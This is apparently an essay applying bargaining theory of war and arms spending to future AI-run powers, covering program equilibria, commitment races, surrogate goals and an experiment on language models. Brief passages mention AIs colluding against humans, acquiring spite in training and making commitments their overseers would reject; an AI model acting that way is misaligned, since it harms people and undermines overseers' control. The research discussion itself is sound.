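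The comparisons do show that societies with similar technology can spend very different amounts on enforcement. In African manufacturing surveys from the 1990s, Zambia had two and a half times as many supervisors per employee as Ghana, even after adjusting for the mix of industries. Some of the difference between countries may come from unpaid enforcement. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that the Swiss may rely more on their neighbors' disapproval, while Americans are more likely to call the police about a noisy party. Enforcement costs little where people have absorbed the rules or expect one another to follow them.

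### Why the shares have been low

Rivalry between states has usually been affordable, which is a reason to expect low military overhead in space. Most states keep armies against neighbors they distrust, and most of them spend a few percent of output on it. If AI-run powers behaved like the states of 2025, they would spend a similar share.

The contest model gives a reason to doubt that military spending would stay this low between AI-run powers. For two equal powers with m = 1, spending 2.5% of output is an equilibrium only if each could seize 5% of an undefended rival's output. With ten powers, the figure is below 3%. A country with no army or allies today could surely lose much more. Something other than small potential losses must therefore be holding spending down, and each likely explanation depends on conditions that may not hold between such powers.

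One of them is alliances. NATO's members account for 55% of world military spending, and for decades the European ones could keep their own budgets small because the United States had promised to defend them. European military spending doubled between 2016 and 2025, and SIPRI gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about the American promise as main reasons. Germany's spending rose from 1.1% to 2.3% of output and Poland's from 1.9% to 4.5%. We can't tell from these increases how much came from doubt and how much from the war, but they suggest that part of the earlier saving depended on trust in an ally. AI-run powers could form alliances too, but they would save as much only if the ally could arrive in time to help, which is easier within one solar system than between stars.

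Nuclear deterrence has also helped limit military spending, because a country can make an attack on itself unbearably dangerous without matching every weapon its rival owns. In 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion to its new nuclear-armed submarines, about 1% of its military spending. But deterrence doesn't guarantee a small budget. The United States also had nuclear weapons in 1953, when it was spending about 14% of its output on defense. Deterrence also works only if the weapons can survive a surprise attack and the enemy has something to lose. An AI-run power with copies of itself in a thousand star systems might not fear losing one of them.

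Trade probably does less to prevent war in space than on Earth. States that depend on each other's goods lose income when they fight, and much modern wealth consists of skills and institutions that a conqueror would struggle to use. A power that can build everything from its own star and asteroids would lose less if trade stopped. Even on Earth the effect is limited. Western sanctions forced Russia to import components through other countries and raised some of its costs, but its military spending has grown every year since 2022.

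Military spending also competes with other things people want from their governments. Britain has cut foreign aid to pay for its military and may have to raise taxes or cut other services to reach its next spending target, which gives it a political reason to go slowly. A power run by AI systems might have no voters to object, but unless its only goal was to maximize its power, every warship it built would leave fewer resources for its other goals.

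### Machine guards and no subsistence floor

Human societies can devote to war only what is left after keeping their people alive. When most families farmed and had little to spare, an army that took a fifth of output would have caused hunger. Industrial economies produce far more than their people need to survive, so they could spend half or more of their output on the world wars. Machines need energy and repair, but an AI-run power could switch off most of its civilian machines without permanent loss. It might be able to devote 95% of its resources to a war for as long as its star supplied energy.

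Removing the subsistence floor wouldn't by itself raise peacetime spending, because governments that spend 2.5% are already far from starving their citizens. It matters when powers are badly exposed. Ten equal powers with everything exposed and m = 1 would each want to spend 90%, a level that machines could survive but human populations hardly could. Weak powers also last longer without a floor, so more rivals may remain in the contest.

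In the basic model, cheaper mechanical guards don't reduce military spending when both rivals can buy them. If a robot does the work of ten soldiers for the cost of one, a power could keep the same protection for a tenth of the cost. Instead, both powers buy ten times as many robots as that would require and spend as much as before. Russia has moved toward large numbers of cheaper weapons, including drones, to limit its operating costs, and its total military spending still rose by 5.9% in 2025. This is consistent with the model, but one country at war can't prove the general point.

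The savings are more plausible against thieves and slackers, because a thief usually can't match an owner's spending. In the 1980s, American trucking companies installed recorders that logged each truck's speed and idle time. Drivers slowed down, and the companies took business from truckers who owned their own vehicles. Bowles and Jayadev's count leaves out the workers who made the recorders, because it measures protection by occupation. By that measure, an economy whose guards were all machines would have no guard labor even if half its energy went into them, so its protection would have to be measured by the share of resources used.

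Others expect machines and guards to increase together. In *Guards, Workers, Machines*, Frase (2014) recalls his earlier sketch of a future with abundant wealth, great inequality and ecological scarcity, in which guarding becomes more important. The argument depends on the owners of that wealth still facing people who want a share of it. An AI-run power whose machines share its goals could manage with almost none of the supervision that human firms pay for. But if it has to supervise its workers, and also their supervisors, this could take more resources than its defenses against other powers.

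Peacetime figures are also a poor guide to long-run spending unless we know how often total war occurs. Suppose powers spend 2.5% of their output in peace and 60% in total war. If they are at total war for four years in every hundred, the average is nearly 5%, with war and peace each contributing about half. At ten years in every hundred, the average is above 8%. On Earth such wars have ended when one side collapsed or surrendered. If neither side could finish a war, both would keep spending at close to the wartime rate.

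## Why rivals fight or stay armed when a settlement would be cheaper

Most wars end in some division of whatever the two sides fought over. If both could roughly foresee that division, they could agree to it at the start and avoid the losses of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rivals who understand those losses sometimes fight anyway. His argument is theoretical, illustrated with historical cases, and would apply to any two rivals who weigh losses against gains.

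### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. In a war, A would win all of it with probability p, and fighting would cost A the amount a and B the amount b. On average A can expect p − a from war, and B can expect 1 − p − b. If A peacefully takes a share x and B takes the rest, both do better than in war whenever

p − a < x < p + b

These divisions make up the *bargaining range*. Its width is a + b, the combined cost of the war, so it exists whenever war costs anything. In Fearon's example, two sides can split $100 or fight for all of it, at a cost of $20 each and with equal chances of winning. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side between $30 and $70. If one side's chance of winning rose to 80%, its share would have to be between $60 and $100. The stronger side would get more but would still have no reason to fight.

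A power with diminishing returns to resources would rather have half the prize for certain than an even chance of all or nothing, so it would settle even if war destroyed nothing. A power that needs more than half the prize to achieve anything it cares about might prefer to gamble. But Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even this power should toss a coin for the prize instead of fighting over it, because the coin can offer the same odds and destroys nothing.

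Some familiar explanations of war therefore don't explain why rivals fight when they could settle. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops a war, but not why the two sides fail to make a deal. One side's expectation of gaining by fighting isn't enough either, since a deal could give it the same gain and leave something over for the other. Fearon finds three explanations that could work in principle: secrets that each side has reason to lie about, promises that nobody can enforce, and prizes that the rivals can't divide.

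### Secrets and bluffing

If both sides in the $100 example felt sure of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Rational rivals can disagree this much only if each knows something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its weapons or how much damage it would accept. They could in principle share this information and settle, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

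Suppose A and B are dividing a prize, and A makes a single demand that B must accept or fight. Each side would win a war half the time, and war would cost A 10% of the prize. A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 30% of the prize and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 10%. If A demands 60% of the prize, B will accept in either case. If A demands 80%, there is a 40% chance of war, but A gets 64% on average after the cost of war, so it takes the risk. If B's costs are low, it would like to warn A, but it would give the same warning if its costs were high, so A ignores it. Fearon proves that in a model like this, announcements that cost nothing generally change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

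In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about that improvement, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without spoiling it. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

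To be believed, a power must spend more resources than a bluffer would, for example by building weapons or mobilizing troops. Secrecy can therefore waste resources even when it doesn't cause a war. It can also give a weak power a reason to fight a war it expects to lose, because fighting may convince others that it is hard to subdue. That reputation would be more useful to a power with many neighbors than to a power with one.

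Secrets about strength and resolve are a poor explanation for long wars, because fighting reveals them. Powell cites evidence from civil wars that after a few years both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve. He also notes that Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain about Hitler's aims. Powers that had lived beside each other for millions of years would presumably have few secrets of this kind, unless new weapons kept creating them.

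### Promises that nobody can enforce

In a *commitment problem*, a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. The two sides may then fight even if they know everything about each other.

A large advantage from striking first creates this problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two equal powers would each lose 10% of the prize in a war, and whichever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each can then expect 55% of the prize from a surprise attack, after subtracting its losses, and no division gives both of them 55%. In general, peace fails when striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses as a share of the prize. Here the increase is 30 points and the combined losses are 20.

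Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused a war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems more dangerous.

Shifts in power seem to have mattered more. In Powell's account of preventive war, a declining power attacks because the rising one can't commit to being generous later. Suppose the declining power has a 70% chance of winning now and a 40% chance from the next period on, and war permanently destroys 10% of all output. Fighting now is worth 63% of all future output to the declining power. If it waits, the rising power can insist on 54% from the next period on, leaving it 46%. Even if the rising power offers its entire share for the first period, the declining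 power attacks if it values each period at least 69% as much as the one before. It attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once it was weaker, even if it expects no future attack.

If both powers are very patient, war follows whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the share of everything that war permanently destroys. With d at 10%, a shift of about 11 points is enough. It has to happen within one period, before the two sides can renegotiate. If power shifts slowly, the declining side can make a series of small concessions, each cheaper than a war. Spacefaring powers that grew at different steady rates could adjust in this way, but a weapons breakthrough might change the odds before a distant rival could respond.

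Germany's fear of growing Russian strength is the standard historical example. Fearon is cautious about it, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down in July 1914. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause one. He also suggests that a rising power can remedy the problem by giving away part of its new strength. European states once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains.

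In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this theory is incomplete unless it explains how fighting solves the commitment problem. In their model, a war is a series of battles, and the destruction eventually makes peace possible by leaving less to gain from further fighting. Powell's model avoids the issue by assuming that the loser disappears.

A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it thought he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. If territory changes hands in small pieces, each of which barely affects the odds of winning a war, the two sides can keep bargaining. War becomes likely only when one piece would change those odds a lot, and few star systems would do so in a territory of millions.

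### Prizes that the rivals can't divide

Rivals may fight because what they dispute can't be divided. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which couldn't be split between two candidates. Fearon considers indivisibility the weakest of his three explanations, because rivals can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have reportedly done to divide construction contracts. Alternating kings in Spain would have been possible in principle, but politically absurd.

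Powell argues that this is really another commitment problem. If each side has a 50% chance of winning a war, a fair lottery would give each the same chance without the losses of war. But the loser may refuse to accept the result.

Matter and energy divide easily, so territorial disputes in space should rarely be hard to settle by splitting what is contested, but disputes over values might be. If one power demands that nobody anywhere create suffering minds, control of half the galaxies would not give it half of what it wants. The other power could still agree to stop creating them in exchange for territory, as long as both could check that it had stopped.

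### Leaders who gain from war

So far each side has been a single actor that bears all the costs of its decisions. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli study leaders whose interests differ from their people's. They call a leader biased if his share of the country's gains from war differs from his share of its costs and risks.

For example, suppose two equal countries have 100 units of wealth each. A war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take another 20 from the loser. Each side is equally likely to win, so each country as a whole expects to lose 10. But a leader whose share of conquered wealth is three times his share of existing wealth would count the 20 as 60. His expected gain is 30, against an expected loss of 10 from defeat and 10 from the fighting, so he favors war, as he would at any ratio above two.

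Jackson and Morelli show that unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war if they can enforce the deal. When leaders are biased enough, no payment works. A country may choose a moderately biased leader because rivals will then pay more to keep the peace.

A ruling faction can also prefer war because victory helps it stay in power. Powell models this as a commitment problem inside a country. Suppose war destroys 10% of the prize, either side is equally likely to win, and whichever faction rules a country keeps everything that country gets. The rival country would concede up to 55% to avoid war. If the ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power after a settlement, that offer is worth 27.5% to it. If victory would raise its chance to 70%, war is worth more, at 31.5%. Both factions would do better if the opposition could promise to share the larger peacetime prize, but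 once in power it would have no reason to keep that promise.

These theories apply to spacefaring powers only if those powers have internal politics. A power run by copies of one AI system might have no factions if the copies shared goals. A company or state whose human leaders kept control of their AI systems could have the same problems as states today.

### Why deterrence costs money every year

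Even when rivals find a peaceful division, they usually have to defend it. *Deterrence* means preventing an attack by making a rival expect to lose more than it would gain. Weapons that an enemy can destroy in a surprise attack may encourage one instead of deterring it. Nuclear states therefore pay for *second-strike* forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate.

The number of weapons a power needs for retaliation depends on how many the enemy could destroy first. Suppose retaliation needs 100 working weapons. If half would survive a surprise attack, the power must own 200. If the enemy learns to find and destroy 90% of them, it must own 1,000 or hide them better. Hiding weapons also costs money. Britain owns four nuclear-armed submarines so that it can always keep at least one at sea while others are in port for repairs or training. Crews need pay, warheads age, and the enemy's sensors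 improve, so even a deterrent that has worked for fifty years needs continued spending.

Some military spending preserves the possibility of a settlement. It pays for forces that can survive a surprise attack, which reduces the advantage of striking first. Without such forces, that advantage would leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the spending has this effect and how much only offsets the other side's.

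Arming to deter a rival also makes a state harder to deter, because peace is less valuable to a state that has to pay for arms. Its rival then needs still more arms to deter it. This effect is central to the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), in which two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms also influence how they settle other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only as long as neither prefers to attack.

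In a simplified example, two equal powers each have an income of 100 units, and a war would destroy 10% of the total, leaving the winner with 180. If neither spends anything on arms, peace is worth 100 to each, so attacking is worthwhile only with a better than 56% chance of winning. If each spends 5, peace is worth 95 and a 53% chance is enough. To deter an attack, each must then hold the other's chance below 53% instead of 56%, which may take more arms. If each spends 10, any chance above 50% is enough, and neither can push the other's chance below 50% without raising its own above it. Spending more than 10 each can't keep the peace.

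Many theories of arms races assume that peaceful states arm because they are unsure of each other's intentions. In Fearon's model, the costs of arming don't depend on that uncertainty. If he is right, powers that knew each other's plans perfectly might still keep large arsenals.

### When war costs less than armed peace

If deterrence is expensive enough, a single decisive war may be cheaper. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Powell quotes the letter to illustrate his "guns-and-butter" model, in which states divide their resources between arms and consumption in every period. A state that eliminates its rival takes over the rival's resources and can stop spending on arms.

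Consider two equal powers that are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average results. Each has resources of 1 per year and spends the share s on arms. War would permanently destroy the share d of everything, and the winner would take the rest and never need arms again. Each power can then compare

peace: 1 − s

war: ½ × 2(1 − d) = 1 − d

War is better for both sides in expectation when the share of income they spend on arms, s, is greater than the share that war would permanently destroy, d. If each has an income of 100, spends 5% on arms, and would see 3% destroyed by war, armed peace is worth 95 to each. The winner of a war would take all the remaining income, 194, and no longer need arms, so an even chance of winning is worth 97. With this much spent on arms, no division of territory can make both prefer peace, because armed peace leaves only 190 to share and the two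 together expect 194 from war. Mutual disarmament would be better for both, at 100 each, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed.

A power that can secretly build up its forces before attacking may choose war even when s is less than d. If war destroys 8% and a surprise build-up raises the attacker's chance of winning to 52%, attacking is worth 95.7, ignoring the one-time cost of the build-up. Peace is worth slightly less, at 95.

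Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this situation "costly peace" and argues that it explains real wars. His main example of arms costs leading to war is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, inspections, air patrols and troops stationed nearby. Coe argues that the expected cost of containment rose over the following decade, as other countries evaded the sanctions and ordinary Iraqis grew poorer, while the expected cost of an invasion fell. The attacks of September 11, 2001 then made the American public willing to consider war.

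The figures he cites don't show whether war or containment was cheaper. One study, which used only information available before the war, estimated that containment would cost $300 billion to $700 billion and war $100 billion to $870 billion. Another put the cost of war between $100 billion and $2 trillion. These ranges overlap so much that either option could have looked cheaper, and they leave out most political and diplomatic damage. The case shows that leaders might plausibly have reasoned this way. It also shows the risk of relying on such forecasts, since many more people thought war had been the worse choice once they had seen what it cost.

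Coe concludes that making war more destructive can prevent it and still leave both powers worse off. In the example with 5% spent on arms, raising the destruction from 3% to 6% would make both powers choose peace, but each would then have 95 instead of an expected 97. This comparison counts only the two powers' resources, so an even chance of annihilation is acceptable for a 2% gain, and the suffering and death of the losing side are left out.

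### How the comparison changes over billions of years

Over a billion years, even a low level of permanent military spending can use more resources than a terrible war that leaves the stars intact. If the war also delayed expansion by a million years, the reachable region would shrink by only about 0.02%, by Ord's estimate. Patient, risk-neutral powers might therefore fight enormously destructive wars to escape modest military budgets, provided that the damage was temporary and victory ended the need for arms.

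Victory might not end the need for arms, because other rivals may remain or new ones may appear. In the contest model with ten equal powers, decisiveness of 1 and 10% of output exposed, each power spends 9% of its output on arms. If one power disappeared and the other nine shared its territory equally, each would still spend 8.9%. A winner's own settlements could also become rivals over time. Suppose two powers in an armed peace each spend 5% of their resources on arms, leaving 95% for other uses. If a war destroyed 3% of their combined resources and the winner still had to spend 4% of what remained on arms, it would have about 93% left.

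Whether a war is worth fighting also depends on how much a power discounts the future, because the costs come early and the savings come later. If a power discounts the future at 1% a year, permanently saving 5% of its output is worth only five years of output today, so it would reject any war that cost more. At a discount rate of one in a million per year, the limit rises to 50,000 years of output. No government is nearly that patient, and whether AI-run powers would be is unknown. Even a patient power has reason to discount savings it may not survive to enjoy.

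Risk aversion is a stronger obstacle to war, but it can make armed peace much more wasteful. Suppose two powers each own 50 times k and value resources by the earlier formula, V = R/(R + k). With 5% spent on arms, peace is worth 0.98 to each. An even chance of winning everything, less 3% destroyed, is worth only 0.49. They would prefer peace until arms took about 98% of their resources, so they might never fight and deterrence could still consume most of what they own.

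## Whether AI-run powers would bargain better

Secrets and unenforceable promises cause much of the trouble between rivals, and advanced AI systems might overcome both better than governments do. A president can't let a rival read his mind, but an AI system could give its rival a copy of itself to question and test. Two AI systems could also build a joint successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton 2022) treats these abilities as a reason for optimism about conflict between advanced AIs. The argument is theoretical, and it needs five premises:

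1. The powers can verify each other's strength and intentions, so bluffing no longer works.
2. They can bind themselves, so a deal holds even after the balance of power shifts.
3. They can calculate roughly how a war would end, and so which settlements both should prefer to it.
4. They gain these abilities, and use them, before they fight or do something else they can't undo.
5. There is some settlement that all of them prefer to war.

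### Agents that can read each other's code

The second premise has the most theory behind it, and most of it starts from the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version used in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016), defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

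| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. In a *program equilibrium*, neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If A switches to a program that always defects, the programs no longer match, so B's program defects too and A gets 1. Two fully exposed powers in the contest model face a similar choice, since each has 100 units if both disarm and 50 if both arm.

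This program is fragile, because adding a comment to the code of one copy makes the two copies defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) solves the problem with programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. These programs can cooperate even if their code differs, and they never cooperate with a program that defects.

Another kind of program simulates its opponent and copies what it does. Two of these would simulate each other forever, so the version in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) has a small probability of cooperating without running the simulation. If that probability is 5%, the chain stops after 20 programs on average. A player who always defects against this program gets an average payoff of 1.1, compared with 2 for cooperating. With three players, the simple version can run forever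 because each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, programs that ignore each other's code can also be in equilibrium. If B's program always defects, A can do no better than to defect too.

The code a power reveals must also be the code that runs its fleets. A power with a thousand star systems could show its rival an honest program and keep a second fleet, run by a different program, behind a distant star. To find that fleet, the rival would have to inspect the territory, as arms inspectors do on Earth, and a large territory has many hiding places. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the more basic concern that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their source code at all.

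### Proving strength without revealing weakness

A power may not want to prove how strong it is, even if it can. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army may be weak or strong, and which has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Its rival won't launch a surprise attack on a guess, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong place than it would gain by hitting the right one. But inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the vulnerable point, so the country keeps them out.

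Suppose two countries dispute a territory, and war would cause each of them losses worth 10% of it. One country would win 60% of the time with a strong army and 30% with a weak one. Its rival thinks the army has only a 20% chance of being strong, so it risks an offer that the country would accept only if its army were weak, and war breaks out whenever the army is strong.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is *conditional disclosure*, in which each side submits a program that reveals its secrets only to a program committed to the agreed settlement. The strong country can then prove its strength without inviting an attack, and the two might settle on 60% for the country and 40% for its rival, instead of the 50% and 30% they would have gotten from war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that many outcomes, including ones that waste nothing, can be equilibria of such a game, as long as each side gets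 at least as much as it could secure if the others were trying to punish it.

The proof assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure. DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an upper limit on how well advanced agents could cooperate, and say that systems at the time lacked the abilities it requires. Clifton suggests a possible method, in which copies of the two AIs inspect each other and send back only the information needed for a deal.

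Clifton points out that a civilization's willingness to fight may depend on too many details to summarize. Its rivals could then learn how willing it is only by running resource-intensive simulations of the whole civilization. This would weaken the first and third premises.

### Abilities that come too late

The fourth premise could fail early in the development of AI. A system that its rivals can't read might be able to design a more transparent successor, but a rival that spent that time on weapons could pull ahead. AIs might also become able to start destructive wars before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. Powers that have settled many stars would presumably be past this stage, so it matters to them mainly if early AIs made commitments that their descendants still have to keep.

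### Commitment races

Even if the powers had no secrets and all their promises were binding, they would still have to choose one settlement from all those they prefer to war. In Fearon's example of two sides dividing $100, both prefer any split between $30 and $70 to fighting, so they can struggle over the $40 in between.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this gives each side a reason to commit as early as possible. His model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

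*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Suppose the resource is worth 100. If neither AI commits to the demand, they split the resource equally. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both commit, they go to war and each is left with 20. An AI that commits therefore gains 10 if its rival hasn't committed and loses 20 if its rival has, so committing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival has committed is below one in three. In one equilibrium, each AI commits a third of the time, and they go to war one time in nine.

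A power could promise to back down if its demand clashed with its rival's, but a rival that knew this would demand more. Better verification helps only if it is fast enough, and news of a commitment takes years to travel between stars.

Sincere ideas of fairness can lead to the same result. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullying but define it differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they have 100 star systems to divide, and would get none if they failed to agree. A values every system equally, while B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, two-thirds of the most each could use. If A used the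 Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B used the Nash solution, they would demand a total of about 117 systems, and each would regard the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI might make such a mistake, because the pressure is to commit before thinking it through, when the AI may be less wise than it would later become. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans today by saying that an AI can bind itself just by altering its own code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. In April 2025 *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid the race by refusing to simulate its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now hopes only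 that the method would keep slightly incompatible demands from escalating to disaster.

Powers could also make layered commitments. Clifton suggests a rule under which two sides whose commitments clash move to a second bargaining process, and to a third if that fails. This reduces the risk, but each process needs its own rules, and the powers could disagree about those too.

### Extortion and surrogate goals

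Better commitment also makes threats more credible. An extortioner threatens to do something it would otherwise have no interest in doing. For example, it might threaten to create suffering minds unless a neighbor hands over ten star systems. If neighbors learn to believe such threats, extortioners have more reason to make them, and some will carry them out when a victim refuses. Clifton warns that small improvements in credibility could therefore increase the total losses from conflict, even if perfect credibility would remove some causes of conflict.

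A *surrogate goal* is meant to make threats less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob's business is unharmed. Likewise, a power that wants to prevent minds from suffering might also come to care about preventing some harmless use of computers, such as simulating clouds.

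Alice does as well as before, so she has no reason to resist the change. But the change doesn't stop extortion. The victim may still give up ten star systems, and an extortioner that carries out its threat still wastes energy. The benefit is that nobody suffers, which could matter far more than the lost resources.

Alice must believe that Bob's agent really cares about burned money, and she must find the new threat at least as attractive as the old one. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides often won't know how attractive each threat is to the other. Bob could encourage Alice to switch by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the old kind of threat. But if she didn't notice the surrogate goal, he would have changed how his agent responds to ordinary threats without gaining anything.

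### Agreeing to make conflict cheaper

Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced formally in 2022. These are changes to how the parties bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained otherwise. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with Chicken. Their version gives B a third option, conceding, which pays A 8 and B nothing. B never chooses it, because swerving always pays more. Before they play, the two sides agree to replace the original payoffs with new ones:

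| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5. To produce these payoffs, the players each say "dare" or "swerve" before doing either, and commit to act on the result. For example, if A says dare and B says swerve, B actually concedes and A pays B 3. If both say dare, they draw lots, with a 5/12 probability of a real crash; otherwise both swerve. Only the scale of the payoffs has changed, so the players should make the same choices as before and get at least as much from every outcome.

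An outside party can also help. Suppose neither player can concede, and they promise to pay an outsider a total of 24 whenever both say dare, instead of crashing. Each still ends up with −9, so the incentives are the same, but nothing is destroyed. An outsider who expects to be paid one time in 36 would give them up to two-thirds of a unit in advance for the promise. Warring powers would have to give a third party what the war would have destroyed, and both sides would have to trust that party to stay out of the dispute.

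DiGiovanni's main example for AIs is a simulated war. The two sides bargain as they otherwise would, and if they fail to agree, they honor the result of a simulation instead of fighting. He names single combat as a possible historical precedent. A simulated war, like a lottery, works only if the loser is bound to accept the result.

An arrangement that makes conflict less damaging may also tempt each side to demand more. A power might therefore join only if it could verify that its rival would demand the same without the arrangement, which is harder than reading a treaty. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their original demands would have led to conflict. According to DiGiovanni, the paper gives conditions under which each side would choose to use such a program and would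 do no worse than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. Two powers that had each demanded 60% would then get at least 40% each. But the result depends on assumptions about how each side expects a rival to behave if that rival refuses to join.

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which creates another bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three actions per player to nine. Improvements were more common and more valuable when players could pay each other, but payments also tended to make it harder to agree on one, since they let each side claim more of the gain. Random games are a poor guide to how often real disputes have such improvements.

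### Parties that want conflict

None of these methods works on a power that prefers conflict to every settlement on offer. Clifton considers such complete spite unlikely, but milder spite also makes peace harder. In Fearon's example, where war costs each side $20, if each side counts a dollar lost by its rival as 50 cents gained, the range of splits that both prefer to war shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. If each values its rival's loss as highly as its own gain, only an equal split is left, and both sides are indifferent between that and war.

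AIs might acquire a preference for harming rivals in training. If developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can succeed by harming the others, even if it does somewhat worse itself. An unforgiving AI, which would rather punish its rival forever than accept a second-best deal, is just as dangerous as one whose commitment is incompatible with its rival's. Power-maximizing AIs are a related problem, because they may value the weapons that a settlement would remove.

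The Center on Long-Term Risk is a British charity whose research agenda covers cooperation and conflict between AIs. Its introduction to the subject, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, gives two conditions for such work to matter. AIs must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict on their own. Building AIs that try to do what their overseers want must also be either insufficient or unnecessary to prevent such conflict. It might be insufficient if obedient AIs made disastrous commitments that their overseers would have rejected on reflection. Obedience might also be unnecessary, since developers who failed to achieve it might still keep an AI from becoming spiteful. The charity also warns that AIs that cooperate better with each other could collude against humans.

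### Experiments with language models

Experiments can test whether current AI systems respond to bargaining problems as their designers intend. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as baking pineapple pizzas. The models usually answered each question 20 times. A model succeeded if it gave in to the money-burning threat as often as an unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one.

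Explaining the goal in a prompt worked badly. Further training on example answers came closest to the target, and a three-step method did almost as well. In that method, the model detects a money-burning threat, translates it into the ordinary version, and then answers that version without seeing the original. The researchers also checked 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices there by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

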